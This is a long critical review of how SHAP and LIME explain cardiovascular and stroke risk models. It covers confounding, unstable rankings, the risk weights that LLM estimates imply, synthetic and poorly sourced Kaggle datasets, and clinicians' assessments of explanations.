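Moshawih and colleagues print the explanation for one patient. Lipid-lowering medication contributes +0.49, while age and the variability of systolic pressure contribute +0.37 each. The patient's average and first recorded systolic pressures contribute only about 0.02. The contributions bring the total from a baseline of −0.04 to 0.943, which they call the "final estimated risk". A probability can't be negative, so the scale must be log-odds, and 0.943 means a risk of 72%, not 94%.

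Lipid-lowering drugs prevent heart attacks, and the most likely explanation for their place at the top is confounding by indication, which arises when doctors give a treatment to people who were already at higher risk. Suppose 1,000 people have a risk of 20% and another 1,000 have a risk of 5%. Doctors give a drug to 800 of the first group and 100 of the second, and it cuts the risk of everyone who takes it by a quarter. About 124 of the 900 people on the drug will have an event (13.8%), compared with 85 of the 1,100 others (7.7%). A model that includes the prescription but not the original risk will correctly predict more events among people on the drug, and a faithful explanation will show the drug raising the prediction. If the model also included the original risk, the drug would lower the prediction.

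Moshawih and colleagues give much the same account. Their model has no cholesterol measurements, and a prescription suggests that a doctor once found high cholesterol. This probably doesn't fully explain the ranking. In the full national data, 49.6% of patients with cardiovascular disease took lipid-lowering drugs, compared with 47.3% of the others. The gap for blood pressure drugs was much wider, at 56.9% and 48.3%, yet lipid-lowering drugs lead the ranking. These proportions may be different in the 4,672 selected records. The researchers also counted tablets dispensed over the whole study period. If the count includes tablets dispensed after a heart attack, the ranking partly reflects treatment, because doctors routinely prescribe statins to patients who have had one.

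An attribution can have the opposite sign from a drug's known effect. In *Interpretable machine learning for cardiovascular disease risk prediction in cancer survivors*, not having received anti-HER2 therapy raises the predicted risk, although these breast cancer drugs can weaken the heart muscle. Doctors check heart function before prescribing them and tend to avoid them in patients with weak hearts, so the patients who receive them are healthier to begin with. Most of those patients are also women, for whom the model predicts lower risk. The attribution may still be useful for prediction, but a doctor who took it as a reason to prescribe these drugs could harm a patient.

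The number of glucose tests in the Stanford one-year model reflects care-seeking and doctors' concern. Doctors repeat a test when a result worries them or when a patient is ill for another reason. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also counted anyone with a later diagnosis code for ischaemic heart disease as a case, and each visit to a doctor is another chance to receive one. The Stanford model is a real counterpart to the hypothetical hospital one that depended on how often staff measured blood pressure, but here SHAP revealed the role of the test count.

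Diuretics are in the same top ten. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues interpret them as a sign of high blood pressure, for which they are a common treatment. But doctors also prescribe them for the swelling and breathlessness of heart failure, so a diuretic could equally be a sign that the patient already has it.

### Future events and existing disease

Symptoms should rank highest in a model that detects existing disease, because the disease causes them. *Identification of cardiovascular disease in patients with kidney stone disease* describes such a model, in which chest pain ranks first of 15 inputs, ahead of age and hypertension, and smoking ranks fourteenth. A cardiologist could accept chest pain in first place for diagnosis, but in a model meant to choose healthy people for preventive treatment, the same result would suggest that many of those people were already ill.

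Smoking is harder to interpret in such data because people often quit after a diagnosis, so current smoking can look harmless among patients who already have the disease. Treatment also lowers blood pressure and cholesterol after a diagnosis. A low rank for any of these factors in a detection model is therefore weak evidence about what causes heart disease, and it doesn't contradict the cohort studies, which measured the factors before the disease developed.

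Some papers combine the two tasks. *A hybrid deep learning and large language model framework* presents its model as a predictor of major cardiac events, but the inputs include chest pain, breathlessness and swollen legs, and chest pain ranks first. The Stanford one-year model may also combine them. Its top ten includes heart and lung symptoms, which are missing from the five-year model's top ten. Someone who has chest symptoms and is diagnosed six months later probably already had the disease when the symptoms were recorded. However, the one-year data contain only 355 cases, so chance could explain some of the difference between the models.

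A third kind of outcome is a label for high risk. The model in *Triangulating evidence for cardiometabolic Index* classifies people as "CVD high-risk", and LDL cholesterol ranks first of its seven inputs, with age fifth. If the label came from a guideline that uses LDL, the ranking would mostly reflect that guideline, as explanations of the Framingham score reflect its chart, and would not be evidence about who has heart attacks.

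### How stable the rankings are

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Most published values come from models of conditions other than cardiovascular disease, but the methods are the same.

The most informative test is to recalculate the ranking on many random resamples of the patients. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* did this for a model with 20 inputs. Age came first in essentially every resample. Sex ranged from second to seventh, and body-mass index from eighth to twentieth. Total cholesterol, HDL and diastolic pressure each ranged across ten or more places. In cohort research, cholesterol is also the factor whose rank depends most on how importance is measured, so finding it in third or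 eighth place in one paper may mean very little.

The same paper reports a Kendall's W of 0.95 across 50 models from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold out part of the data and train on the rest. W measures agreement among rankings, and 1 is perfect agreement. The two results are compatible because models from cross-validation share most of their training patients, and a few inputs that always rank near the top or bottom can keep W high while those in the middle change places. With related inputs grouped, demographic factors ranked first and body measurements second.

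*An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* also reports high agreement between cross-validation folds, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 and 0.88 for the top five inputs in two diabetes datasets. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With five inputs, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.8, so these rankings were nearly identical. But any two training sets in a five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their patients, so this result is only weak evidence that the rankings would hold at a new hospital.

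Changing the explanation method can affect a ranking more than changing the patients. *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients* compared SHAP with Gini importance, which adds up how much each input improves the sorting of patients in a random forest's trees. SHAP ranked cardiovascular disease third and mechanical ventilation fourth, but neither was in the Gini top 15. Platelet count ranked third by Gini importance and tenth by SHAP. The paper suggests that yes/no inputs score low on Gini importance because a tree can split on them only once, but can split many times on a measurement such as platelet count. For the same model, SHAP rankings from the training and test patients had a correlation above 0.90.

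The standard for calling a ranking stable also varies. *Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy* found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between SHAP and other ways of ranking inputs, and took this as evidence of stability. Rankings with correlations that low can still differ greatly in order. *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction* compared three types of model and described the correlations between their SHAP rankings as moderate to strong. Age, systolic pressure, cholesterol and weight stayed near the top, and the rankings differed mostly on daily habits.

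Developers can also change the explanation by choosing the inputs. Jiang and colleagues began with 23 inputs and used SHAP to remove the least important until six remained, with no significant loss of accuracy. Smoking isn't among the six, although half of the patients who developed cardiovascular disease smoked, compared with 40% of the others. An equally accurate model with more inputs could have assigned smoking some importance. Because SHAP helped to choose the six, their importance in the final SHAP ranking partly results from that selection.

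### Language models' risk estimates

A large language model can estimate risk from a written description of a patient, but it has no list of risk factor weights for researchers to look up. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 imaginary patients with 20 risk factors each. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then fitted a linear regression to each language model's answers as a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one. All three language models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

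The table shows how many percentage points each factor adds to the estimate, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Blood pressure treatment | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Abnormal blood fats | 7.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
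| Atrial fibrillation | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Male sex | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Current smoking | 5.4 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Family history | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Systolic pressure 20 mm Hg higher | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| LDL cholesterol 40 mg/dL higher | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Han and colleagues highlight waist–hip ratio and uric acid, whose coefficients are positive for some language models and negative for Gemini. These differences are tiny. A 0.1 increase in waist–hip ratio changes the estimate by at most 0.4 percentage points for any of the three models. The models disagree much more about major factors. Diabetes adds three times as many points in GPT-4's surrogate as in Gemini's. Among the eight yes/no factors in the table, smoking ranks third for Claude, seventh for GPT-4 and last for Gemini. Spearman correlations between the three models' rankings, calculated from the same coefficients, are only 0.45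 to 0.57.

The surrogates predict almost equally well, even though they give quite different weights to diabetes and smoking. Han and colleagues tested them on 357,113 UK Biobank volunteers, 22,866 of whom had a heart attack or ischaemic stroke within ten years. The C-index was 0.736 for GPT-4's surrogate, 0.740 for Claude's and 0.732 for Gemini's, compared with 0.720 for the 2008 Framingham model.

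The ranking also depends on which risk factors the prompt mentions. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4 with only eight risk factors. Male sex added 13.5 points, diabetes 10.8, smoking 9.0 and blood pressure treatment 3.8. With all 20 factors, the order of these four was diabetes, treatment, sex, smoking. The researchers drew each factor independently, so dropping some from the regression would hardly have changed the other coefficients. GPT-4 must therefore have given different answers when the prompts mentioned fewer factors. Han and colleagues describe the trends as similar across all the combinations they tried, which is true of the signs of the coefficients but not of this order. The label "treatment" is also doubtful, because their example prompt describes the patient as "without hypertension" and doesn't mention treatment.

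Accuracy on real patients shows that a surrogate formula predicts heart attacks. It doesn't show that the formula describes a language model, although Han and colleagues argue that it supports using the surrogates as explanations. The regressions explain 68% to 88% of the variation in the language models' answers, which is more relevant evidence. The unexplained part can be large for an individual. For a woman of 64 in the example prompt, the printed answer is 9.5%, while the published coefficients give about 20% for GPT-4, 16% for Claude and 12% for Gemini. For a healthy woman of 40, GPT-4's coefficients give a risk below −10%.

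Risk factors tend to multiply risk, but a linear formula adds the same number of points for a given factor in every patient. Half of the imaginary patients had diabetes, half had kidney disease, and so on, which made them far sicker than the UK Biobank volunteers. Han and colleagues reason that these proportions shouldn't affect the coefficients, but that is true only if the language models' estimates also add up this way. If the estimates multiply, as the percentages on the Framingham chart do, a factor adds more points in a sick population than in a healthy one. The coefficients are useful as a rough average over the imaginary patients, but much less useful for explaining any one answer.

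### Agreement judged afterwards

Many papers end their SHAP analysis by stating that the results agree with clinical knowledge. *Comparative analysis of machine learning techniques for cardiovascular disease prediction* states, "This ranking aligns with accepted clinical knowledge", and supports the claim by naming high cholesterol, older age and high systolic pressure as the three main risk factors. In its ranking, systolic pressure is far ahead, followed by age and cholesterol, and smoking contributes minimally. A reader who had first written down an expected order, with age at the top and smoking among the leading modifiable factors, would have found two clear disagreements. Kırboğa and Küçüksille's *Identifying Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors in Adults with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also cites the literature in support of its results, although smoking came ninth of 11 inputs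 in one of its rankings. Its data came from a public file of unclear origin.

The Jordanian study treats opposite effects of blood pressure drugs as consistent with what is known. For the patient in its example, not taking these drugs lowers the prediction. The paper connects this with the higher rate of cardiovascular disease among people with untreated hypertension, which would suggest that not taking them raises it. Across all patients, the paper describes the drugs as protective. Both effects can occur in a model with interactions, but because the paper accepts either one as evidence that the predictions "align with established pathophysiology", it seems that no result for these drugs could have counted against the model.

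Zambrano Chaves and colleagues write that seeing well-known risk factors among the top predictors raises trust. A diagnosis of diabetes was not a prominent factor, and they suggest that glucose levels may simply be a better measure of risk. That is reasonable, but the comparison cannot count against the model if every expected factor is treated as confirmation and every missing one is explained.

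The cohort research makes agreement easier still, because it offers several orders to choose from. The measures that Pencina and colleagues calculated for all four modifiable factors rank blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes in four different orders. Four factors can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order matches a published one one time in six. If orders with two neighbouring factors swapped also count, 12 of the 24 qualify. A claim of agreement that doesn't specify which order was matched, or how closely, is therefore weak evidence, because a random order would satisfy it about half the time. Agreement that age comes first is stronger evidence, since a random ranking of 20 inputs would put age first only one time in 20, but few people doubted that age comes first.

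Stating the aim in advance helps only if the comparison is specific. In *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of 469,496 patients in England. Their methods section includes a SHAP check for consistency with established risk factors, but doesn't specify a reference ranking or how much agreement would count as consistent. Some of their models also use the patient's QRISK3 score as an input. Because that score already combines age, blood pressure, smoking and many other factors, SHAP could assign it some of the importance that would otherwise go to those factors. A comparison with clinical rankings would therefore need a rule for handling the score.

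Han and colleagues ran a sharper test in a separate experiment on kidney function, where they knew the right answer in advance. Doctors once used a 2009 equation that multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, but medical societies have since rejected that adjustment, so the right multiplier was 1. The researchers found multipliers of 1.008 for Gemini, 1.153 for GPT-4 and 1.227 for Claude, so two of the three language models clearly disagreed with current medical knowledge.

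## Synthetic data and data of unknown origin

Most of the models in the last section learned from real patients' records. Hospitals can't share such records freely, so many researchers who use SHAP or LIME turn to other data. Some of these data are synthetic, meaning that a rule or a program produced every record. Bezerra and colleagues used a grid of every combination of inputs the Framingham chart accepts. Other researchers write a causal model of how each risk factor affects the others and the outcome, then have a computer draw imaginary patients from it. Researchers can also fit a program to real records and use it to generate new ones that imitate them.

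Some public files look like patient records, but nobody can establish whether they were collected from patients, simulated or made up. An explanation method gives the same kind of output for any of these data, but what that output reveals about patients depends on where the data came from.

### Counting every combination once

A grid contains every combination of input values, so a researcher can use it to prove facts about a model, such as that no man of 65 or over can reach the low-risk category on the Framingham chart. The explanation for a single patient also doesn't depend on how common his values are.

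An average over the grid counts a very rare combination of risk factors as much as a very common one. Of the 22,000 combinations, about 19,000 are at moderate or high risk, half are for smokers, half are for people with diabetes, and a quarter are for smokers with diabetes. If 20% of a population smoked, 5% had diabetes and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be smokers with diabetes.

The table shows how much this affects a global SHAP ranking. We calculated the figures from the men's points; they are not results from the paper. They give each factor's average absolute SHAP value, first with every combination equally common and then with assumed rates of 20% for smoking and 5% for diabetes, leaving the rest of the grid unchanged.

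| Factor | All combinations equally common | 20% smoke, 5% have diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Smoking | 2.0 | 1.28 |
| Diabetes | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Systolic pressure | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| HDL cholesterol | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total cholesterol | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Treatment for blood pressure | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Blood pressure rises from fourth place to second, and diabetes falls from third to last, although the chart still gives 3 points for diabetes. Diabetes stays last unless more than 21% of the men have it. The order of smoking and blood pressure is less stable, because smoking ranks above blood pressure again once about 24% of the men smoke.

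The average man's risk category also differs: he is at high risk on the grid, with 15.6 points, but at moderate risk in the second population, with about 13.

The way the chart divides measurements into bands has a similar effect. The men's grid has a single band for systolic pressures from 140 to 159, while the women's has two. If the men's grid also had two, the figure for untreated blood pressure would fall from 1.44 to 1.33. The grid would contain more men with moderately raised blood pressure, but no patient's score would change.

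Bezerra and colleagues report frequencies averaged over the same grid. Weighting each combination by how common it is could raise or lower these frequencies, since not smoking can be a necessary part of the explanation for a low risk. The weights could come from a health survey, such as the American one that Huang and colleagues used.

### Simulated patients and known answers

*PRIME-CVD* (Kuo, Tania and colleagues, 2026) describes a cohort of 50,000 simulated adults built for teaching. A program first draws each person's age and level of neighbourhood disadvantage, using Australian population statistics. Next it draws smoking and body-mass index, making both worse in disadvantaged areas. It then draws diabetes, chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), with probabilities based on published studies. Blood pressure, kidney function and HbA1c (a measure of long-term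 blood sugar) follow. Finally, the program draws the time of any cardiovascular event from a formula tuned so that about 4% of people have one within five years.

With such a cohort, a researcher can test faithfulness by treating the program's own event formula as the model, running SHAP or LIME on it and comparing the attributions with the correct ones. The formula is enough to calculate interventional SHAP values for any chosen background. Conditional SHAP values are hard to estimate from real records, but the causal graph makes it possible to calculate them because the program can generate as many people with a given blood pressure as the calculation needs.

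A Cox model that Kuo and colleagues fitted to the cohort roughly indicates what explanations should show. Diabetes multiplies the event rate by 4.15 and current smoking by only 1.18. About 7.4% of the simulated adults have diabetes and 10.1% smoke. From figures like these, we estimate that a faithful method should give the Cox model average absolute SHAP values, on the log scale, of about 0.3 for age, 0.2 each for diabetes and HbA1c, 0.1 for systolic pressure and 0.06 for smoking. The estimates are rough because the published hazard ratios are rounded.

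A cardiologist would probably object to smoking ranking so low. In the American cohorts that Pencina and colleagues analysed, the same calculation gave smoking 0.19, second only to blood pressure among the modifiable factors. An explanation method that ranked smoking second here would seem more sensible but would misrepresent the model.

Kidney disease is an even better test. In the causal graph, it raises blood pressure, worsens kidney function and makes atrial fibrillation more likely. The Cox model includes all three as separate inputs, and kidney disease has a hazard ratio of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.26). Interventional SHAP should therefore give it almost no attribution. Conditional SHAP should give it some, because knowing that a person has kidney disease changes what we expect the other three inputs to be. A benchmark that doesn't specify which version of SHAP it is testing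 could mark a correct attribution as an error.

A faithful attribution can still mislead readers, for example about neighbourhood disadvantage. In the most disadvantaged fifth of the cohort, 4.28% of people have an event, compared with 3.37% in the least disadvantaged fifth. But the adjusted hazard ratio between these groups is 1.00, because disadvantage acts through body-mass index and smoking, which are also in the model. An attribution near zero would therefore be correct for the Cox model, but it would not mean that disadvantage had no effect on these people.

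Researchers also have to decide whether to score the explanation against the program that generated the data or against the model trained on that data. Diabetes and HbA1c carry much of the same information, so a boosted tree could rely mostly on HbA1c and predict just as well. A SHAP ranking that put HbA1c far above diabetes would then be faithful to the tree, even though it didn't match the program. Researchers who compared the ranking only with the program would blame SHAP for a mismatch that arose in training.

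Biradar and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with data on criminal defendants by writing the model themselves, so they could count how often SHAP and formal feature attribution detected its reliance on race. Their results measure faithfulness directly, which a comparison with expert opinion cannot do. But because the model was designed to deceive, the results probably understate how well SHAP does on ordinary models.

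Explanations of models trained on PRIME-CVD cannot show which factors matter in patients. Kuo and colleagues report that hazard ratios fitted to this synthetic cohort closely resemble those in recent Australian studies. That is a useful check on their programming, but they had taken the effects from published research. If they had mistakenly made smoking protective, a well-trained model would have learned that, and a faithful explanation would have shown it. The cohort also has no columns for sex or cholesterol, so neither could appear in a ranking, however important it is in reality. Kuo and colleagues write that PRIME-CVD is "not a substitute for real clinical data" and that nobody should use models trained on it in a clinic.

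### Records that imitate real ones

A program fitted to patient records carries information about patients. In *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026) started with data from 359 women aged 40 to 69 at a hospital in Bern. They estimated how each measurement varied on its own and fitted a copula, a function that describes how the measurements vary together. Drawing from the copula and converting the results back to ordinary units gives new records, such as one for a woman with a plausible combination of age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

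Researchers judge synthetic records by three qualities. Fidelity is how closely the records resemble the original data statistically, utility is how well they suit a particular purpose, and privacy is how little they reveal about the original patients. These qualities conflict, since an exact copy of the 359 original records would have perfect fidelity and no privacy.

At best, an explanation based on synthetic records shows what it would have shown on the originals, but it can show less if the program that generated the records missed a pattern. Suppose smoking raised risk much more in women under 55 than in older women. A program could reproduce the spread of every measurement and the correlation between every pair but lose this pattern, and no explanation of a model trained on its output could recover it. Faul and colleagues chose a more flexible copula than usual partly to capture complicated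 relationships, but only a limited number of these can be estimated from 359 women.

Generating more synthetic records doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small original sample. A program fitted to 359 women could produce a million records, and a SHAP ranking would hardly change from one random half of them to the other. That stability would apply only to the program's output, and the uncertainty about real women would still be that of a sample of 359.

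Faul and colleagues measure utility by training a model on the generated records and testing it on real ones. A similar comparison would work for explanations if whoever holds the original data trained one model on each set, ranked each model's inputs by importance and published the difference. Even if the rankings agreed, they would be little evidence about heart attacks, because the models predict each woman's SCORE2 risk, which the researchers want to estimate when her blood pressure and cholesterol are missing. The explanations would therefore mostly reflect the SCORE2 formula.

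### Two files from Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where users upload data for others to analyse. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two large health datasets on the site, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study.

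Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction studies based on these two files. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the studies' models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that researchers built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online in July. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

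Basic checks would have raised doubts about the data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the files contain thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Papers that gave a source for the stroke data contradicted each other. Two papers named clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

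This evidence doesn't establish that the files are synthetic, because real records that someone copied, altered and stripped of their documentation could look similar. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), described the files as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The published abstract says only that the researchers could not verify the files' authenticity. Whether the files are synthetic or altered hardly matters to a doctor, since a model built on either kind has no known connection to the doctor's patients.

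Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where data come from. A spokesperson called synthetic data on the site "entirely legitimate", but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The spokesperson added that the two files did not break Kaggle's terms of service and that Kaggle would have removed them if they had. The limit on medical use is fair for a benchmark, but these remarks don't establish whether the two files are synthetic, and a user who opens an unlabelled file can't know that the warning applies to it. By contrast, Burns, Richardson and Driessens (2024) labelled their data on heart attacks and strokes as synthetic in the title, *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models*.

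By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two files, according to QUT. Later that month, Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reported that the stroke file was still online and researchers were still training models on it. The headline refers to a different collection, of face photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients. It included film stars and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, had complained to Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that it owned some of the pictures.

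Some researchers defend their use of these datasets by pointing out that many others have used them. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the paper. In a July preprint, researchers defended using the stroke file by saying that more than 100 research articles had used it. They took that figure from the study that had exposed the problem.

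Reviews can make this worse because their readers seldom check the data behind each study. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review from 2024, includes ten articles based on Kaggle data. A reader would have to open all ten to learn which files they used and whether anyone knew where the files came from.

### SHAP and LIME on the stroke file

In *Explainable and Interpretable Model for the Early Detection of Brain Stroke*, Dubey, Tarte and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Kaggle's stroke dataset and used SHAP and LIME to explain the best one, a boosted tree. Their version of the dataset has 4,981 records, 248 of them for people who had a stroke. SHAP ranks age first, followed by average glucose, body-mass index and smoking status. All four are familiar to doctors, and Dubey and colleagues conclude that the explanations make the predictions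 transparent and can help doctors make informed decisions.

The paper's own tables make the ranking less reassuring. In the dataset, 13.8% of people with hypertension had a stroke, compared with 4.0% of those without it. The figures are 17.1% for people with heart disease and 4.3% for those without it. Yet neither condition is in SHAP's top four. Smoking status ranks fourth, although strokes were almost as common among people who had never smoked (4.8%) as among current smokers (5.4%).

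The smoking column codes unknown status as 0, former smokers as 1, people who never smoked as 2 and current smokers as 3. The widest gap is between former smokers, at 8.1%, and people whose status is unknown, at 3.1%, so the model may be using the column largely to identify people with missing information. A doctor who saw "smoking status" ranked fourth would naturally assume that smoking was raising the predicted risk.

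LIME's explanation for one patient shows the effect of these codes. The patient is a 79-year-old woman who has never smoked, and the model gives her an 84% chance of stroke. LIME lists her smoking status among the reasons for this high risk, but the condition it gives is a code of 2 or more, which covers both people who have never smoked and current smokers. It also lists her sex, with the condition that the code is 0 or more, which is true of everyone in the file because women have code 0 and men have code 1.

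The 84% is itself misleading, because Dubey and colleagues balanced the data before training, which raised the share of strokes from 5% of records to half. If the model's probabilities are otherwise accurate, we can convert them back to the original proportions by multiplying the odds by 248/4,733, which puts her risk at about 22%. SHAP and LIME cannot correct this, because they explain whatever number the model produces.

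Dubey and colleagues balanced the data partly by increasing the 248 stroke records to 2,480, apparently by copying them. They then divided the result into five parts for cross-validation. With about ten copies of each stroke record, almost every stroke in the part held out for testing would have had a copy in the training data. The model reached an AUC of 0.97 and detected every stroke, but these results could partly reflect its training on copies of the test records. *Predicting stroke occurrence (2025)*, an independent analysis of an open stroke dataset, reports that more than nine published papers had made the same mistake of oversampling before splitting the data. In its own analysis, performance dropped when the data were split before oversampling.

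Copying may also have affected the SHAP ranking. Glucose and body-mass index take many different values, so they are useful for recognising a particular record, while a yes/no entry such as hypertension is not. This could partly explain why body-mass index ranks third even though its correlation with stroke in the file is only 0.056, compared with 0.131 for hypertension. Testing this would require retraining the model without the copies.

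It is unclear which model the explanations describe. The methods section lists five inputs (age, hypertension, glucose, heart disease and marriage), but the SHAP ranking includes ten, and its third and fourth, body-mass index and smoking status, are not among the five. The paper's table of occupations also probably has the labels for children and government workers swapped. It reports strokes in 33 of 644 children (5.1%) but in only 2 of 673 people with government jobs, although strokes are very rare in children.

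### Why a familiar ranking gives no warning

The tables, the codes and the order of the steps revealed these problems. The list of leading factors would have looked much the same if the data had been perfect. Anyone inventing a stroke dataset would make strokes more common in older people and in people with high glucose, because these risk factors are well known. A model trained on that dataset would learn the pattern, and a faithful explanation would show it. A model trained on PRIME-CVD, in which no patient is real, would also rank age and diabetes near the top.

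A familiar ranking of risk factors is evidence that data are genuine only if genuine data are more likely than invented data to produce it. Here the two are about equally likely to produce it, and invented data may even be more likely to, since their author can leave out the confusing effects of treatment and testing that appear in real records. A familiar ranking therefore can't make up for missing information about where the data came from, though an odd one can be worth following up, as the number of glucose tests was in the Stanford model.

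SHAP values also don't reveal duplicate records, which were one of the clearest signs of trouble in the Kaggle files. If someone copied every record in a file ten times, the average absolute SHAP values for a given model would stay the same. A program that counts identical rows would find the copies in seconds. In a commentary quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2025), Carriero likewise doubts that explainable AI is suitable for judging a model's face validity, meaning whether the model looks reasonable.

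Authors who can't trace their data can still disclose this. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a paper from October 2026, used 1,000 records from a public repository. It states that the documentation doesn't specify whether the measurements came from real patients, and it uses the records only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

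## Checking explanations against clinicians' judgement

When researchers write that a ranking agrees with clinical knowledge, they usually rely on their own idea of what clinicians know. Asking clinicians would be more direct, but Bezerra and colleagues left this to future work. Studies that do consult clinicians mostly ask whether an explanation is useful, which a clinician can answer without knowing whether it describes the model correctly.

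### Ratings of usefulness

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed explanations of heart disease predictions to ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors. In a 30-minute session, each doctor reviewed three patient cases and rated each type of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). The average rating was 4.5 for SHAP plots that rank the factors for all patients together, 4.2 for counterfactuals and 3.1 for LIME. The doctors liked the clarity of the SHAP plots and found LIME too abstract.

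These ratings measure how clear and useful a format seems. A SHAP plot with its bars in the wrong order would have been just as clear, and the doctors could not check the order against the model. Hossain and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this measures agreement about which formats are useful, not about which risk factors matter.

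The paper states separately that its SHAP ranking "aligns with clinical knowledge". The ranking, which comes from a Kaggle dataset of 70,000 records, has systolic pressure first, followed by diastolic pressure and cholesterol. Age is not in the top three, although it ranks well ahead of every other risk factor in cohort studies. The doctors rated the explanations but didn't rank the factors themselves, so their ratings can't support the claim.

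One counterfactual was that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the patient's risk by 15%. A doctor praised this type of explanation, saying "I can tell the patient what to change". The doctor mistook a statement about the model for advice on treatment, the same mistake as with the blood pressure tablets on the Framingham chart.

In Saudi Arabia, Tawfeek, Alrashdi and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular disease detection*, showed SHAP plots to cardiologists from two hospitals. One plot explained why a 62-year-old patient had a high predicted risk of a heart attack. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, accounted for about 38% of the elevated risk score, long-standing diabetes for 19% and family history for 18%. The cardiologists said that age, diabetes and family history were well-known risk factors, and they welcomed the emphasis on C-reactive protein as a new insight.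 The researchers don't report how many cardiologists took part or how their opinions were recorded.

The cardiologists approved of both familiar and unfamiliar factors, but there was reason to question this plot because the model was trained on a database of intensive care patients. Infections and other acute illnesses often raise C-reactive protein in these patients, so the model may have been using C-reactive protein partly as a sign of how ill the patients were.

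In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts found explanations of diagnoses reasonably plausible, comprehensible and complete. But they were reluctant to use them to explain a decision to colleagues, partly because the explanations weren't specific enough to the case.

### Rankings collected separately

A better test compares the explanation with a ranking that clinicians produced independently. The closest example in cardiology is *ECG feature importance rankings cardiologists vs algorithms*, in which Mehari, Sundar and colleagues used electrocardiogram measurements to distinguish three heart conditions from healthy hearts. They compared many methods' rankings of these measurements with the measurements that cardiologists' decision rules use. SHAP and LIME did well, and some other methods gave inconsistent results.

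The cardiologists' decision rules existed before the explanations, so nobody could adjust them to fit. But the rules are for recognising a condition that is already present, and cardiologists have no comparable rule for whether smoking or cholesterol matters more to ten-year risk. A ranking can also match the rules without explaining any model. The chi-squared test also did well in this study, although it uses no model and measures only how strongly each input is associated with the diagnosis in the data.

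Outside cardiology, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, trained a model on 8,464 hospital admissions. Three paediatricians separately rated the importance of each input on a five-point scale. Only three inputs were in both the paediatricians' top ten and SHAP's: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic pressure. If there were 50 inputs in total, two top tens chosen at random would share two on average; if there were 20, they would share five. Liu, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinical reasoning could explain the model's ranking.

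The disagreements deserved more attention. The paediatricians ranked immunodeficiency first, but it is rare, which would lower its average SHAP value. SHAP ranked lowest pulse first and peak temperature second, and neither was in the paediatricians' top ten. The model used only readings from before any transfer to intensive care, so children who were transferred within hours had less time to have a low pulse or a high temperature recorded. This may be partly why their median lowest pulse was higher than other children's (136 against 104) and their median peak temperature lower (37.6°C against 38.4°C). If so, the model was partly detecting how soon the transfer happened, which is close to what it was supposed to predict.

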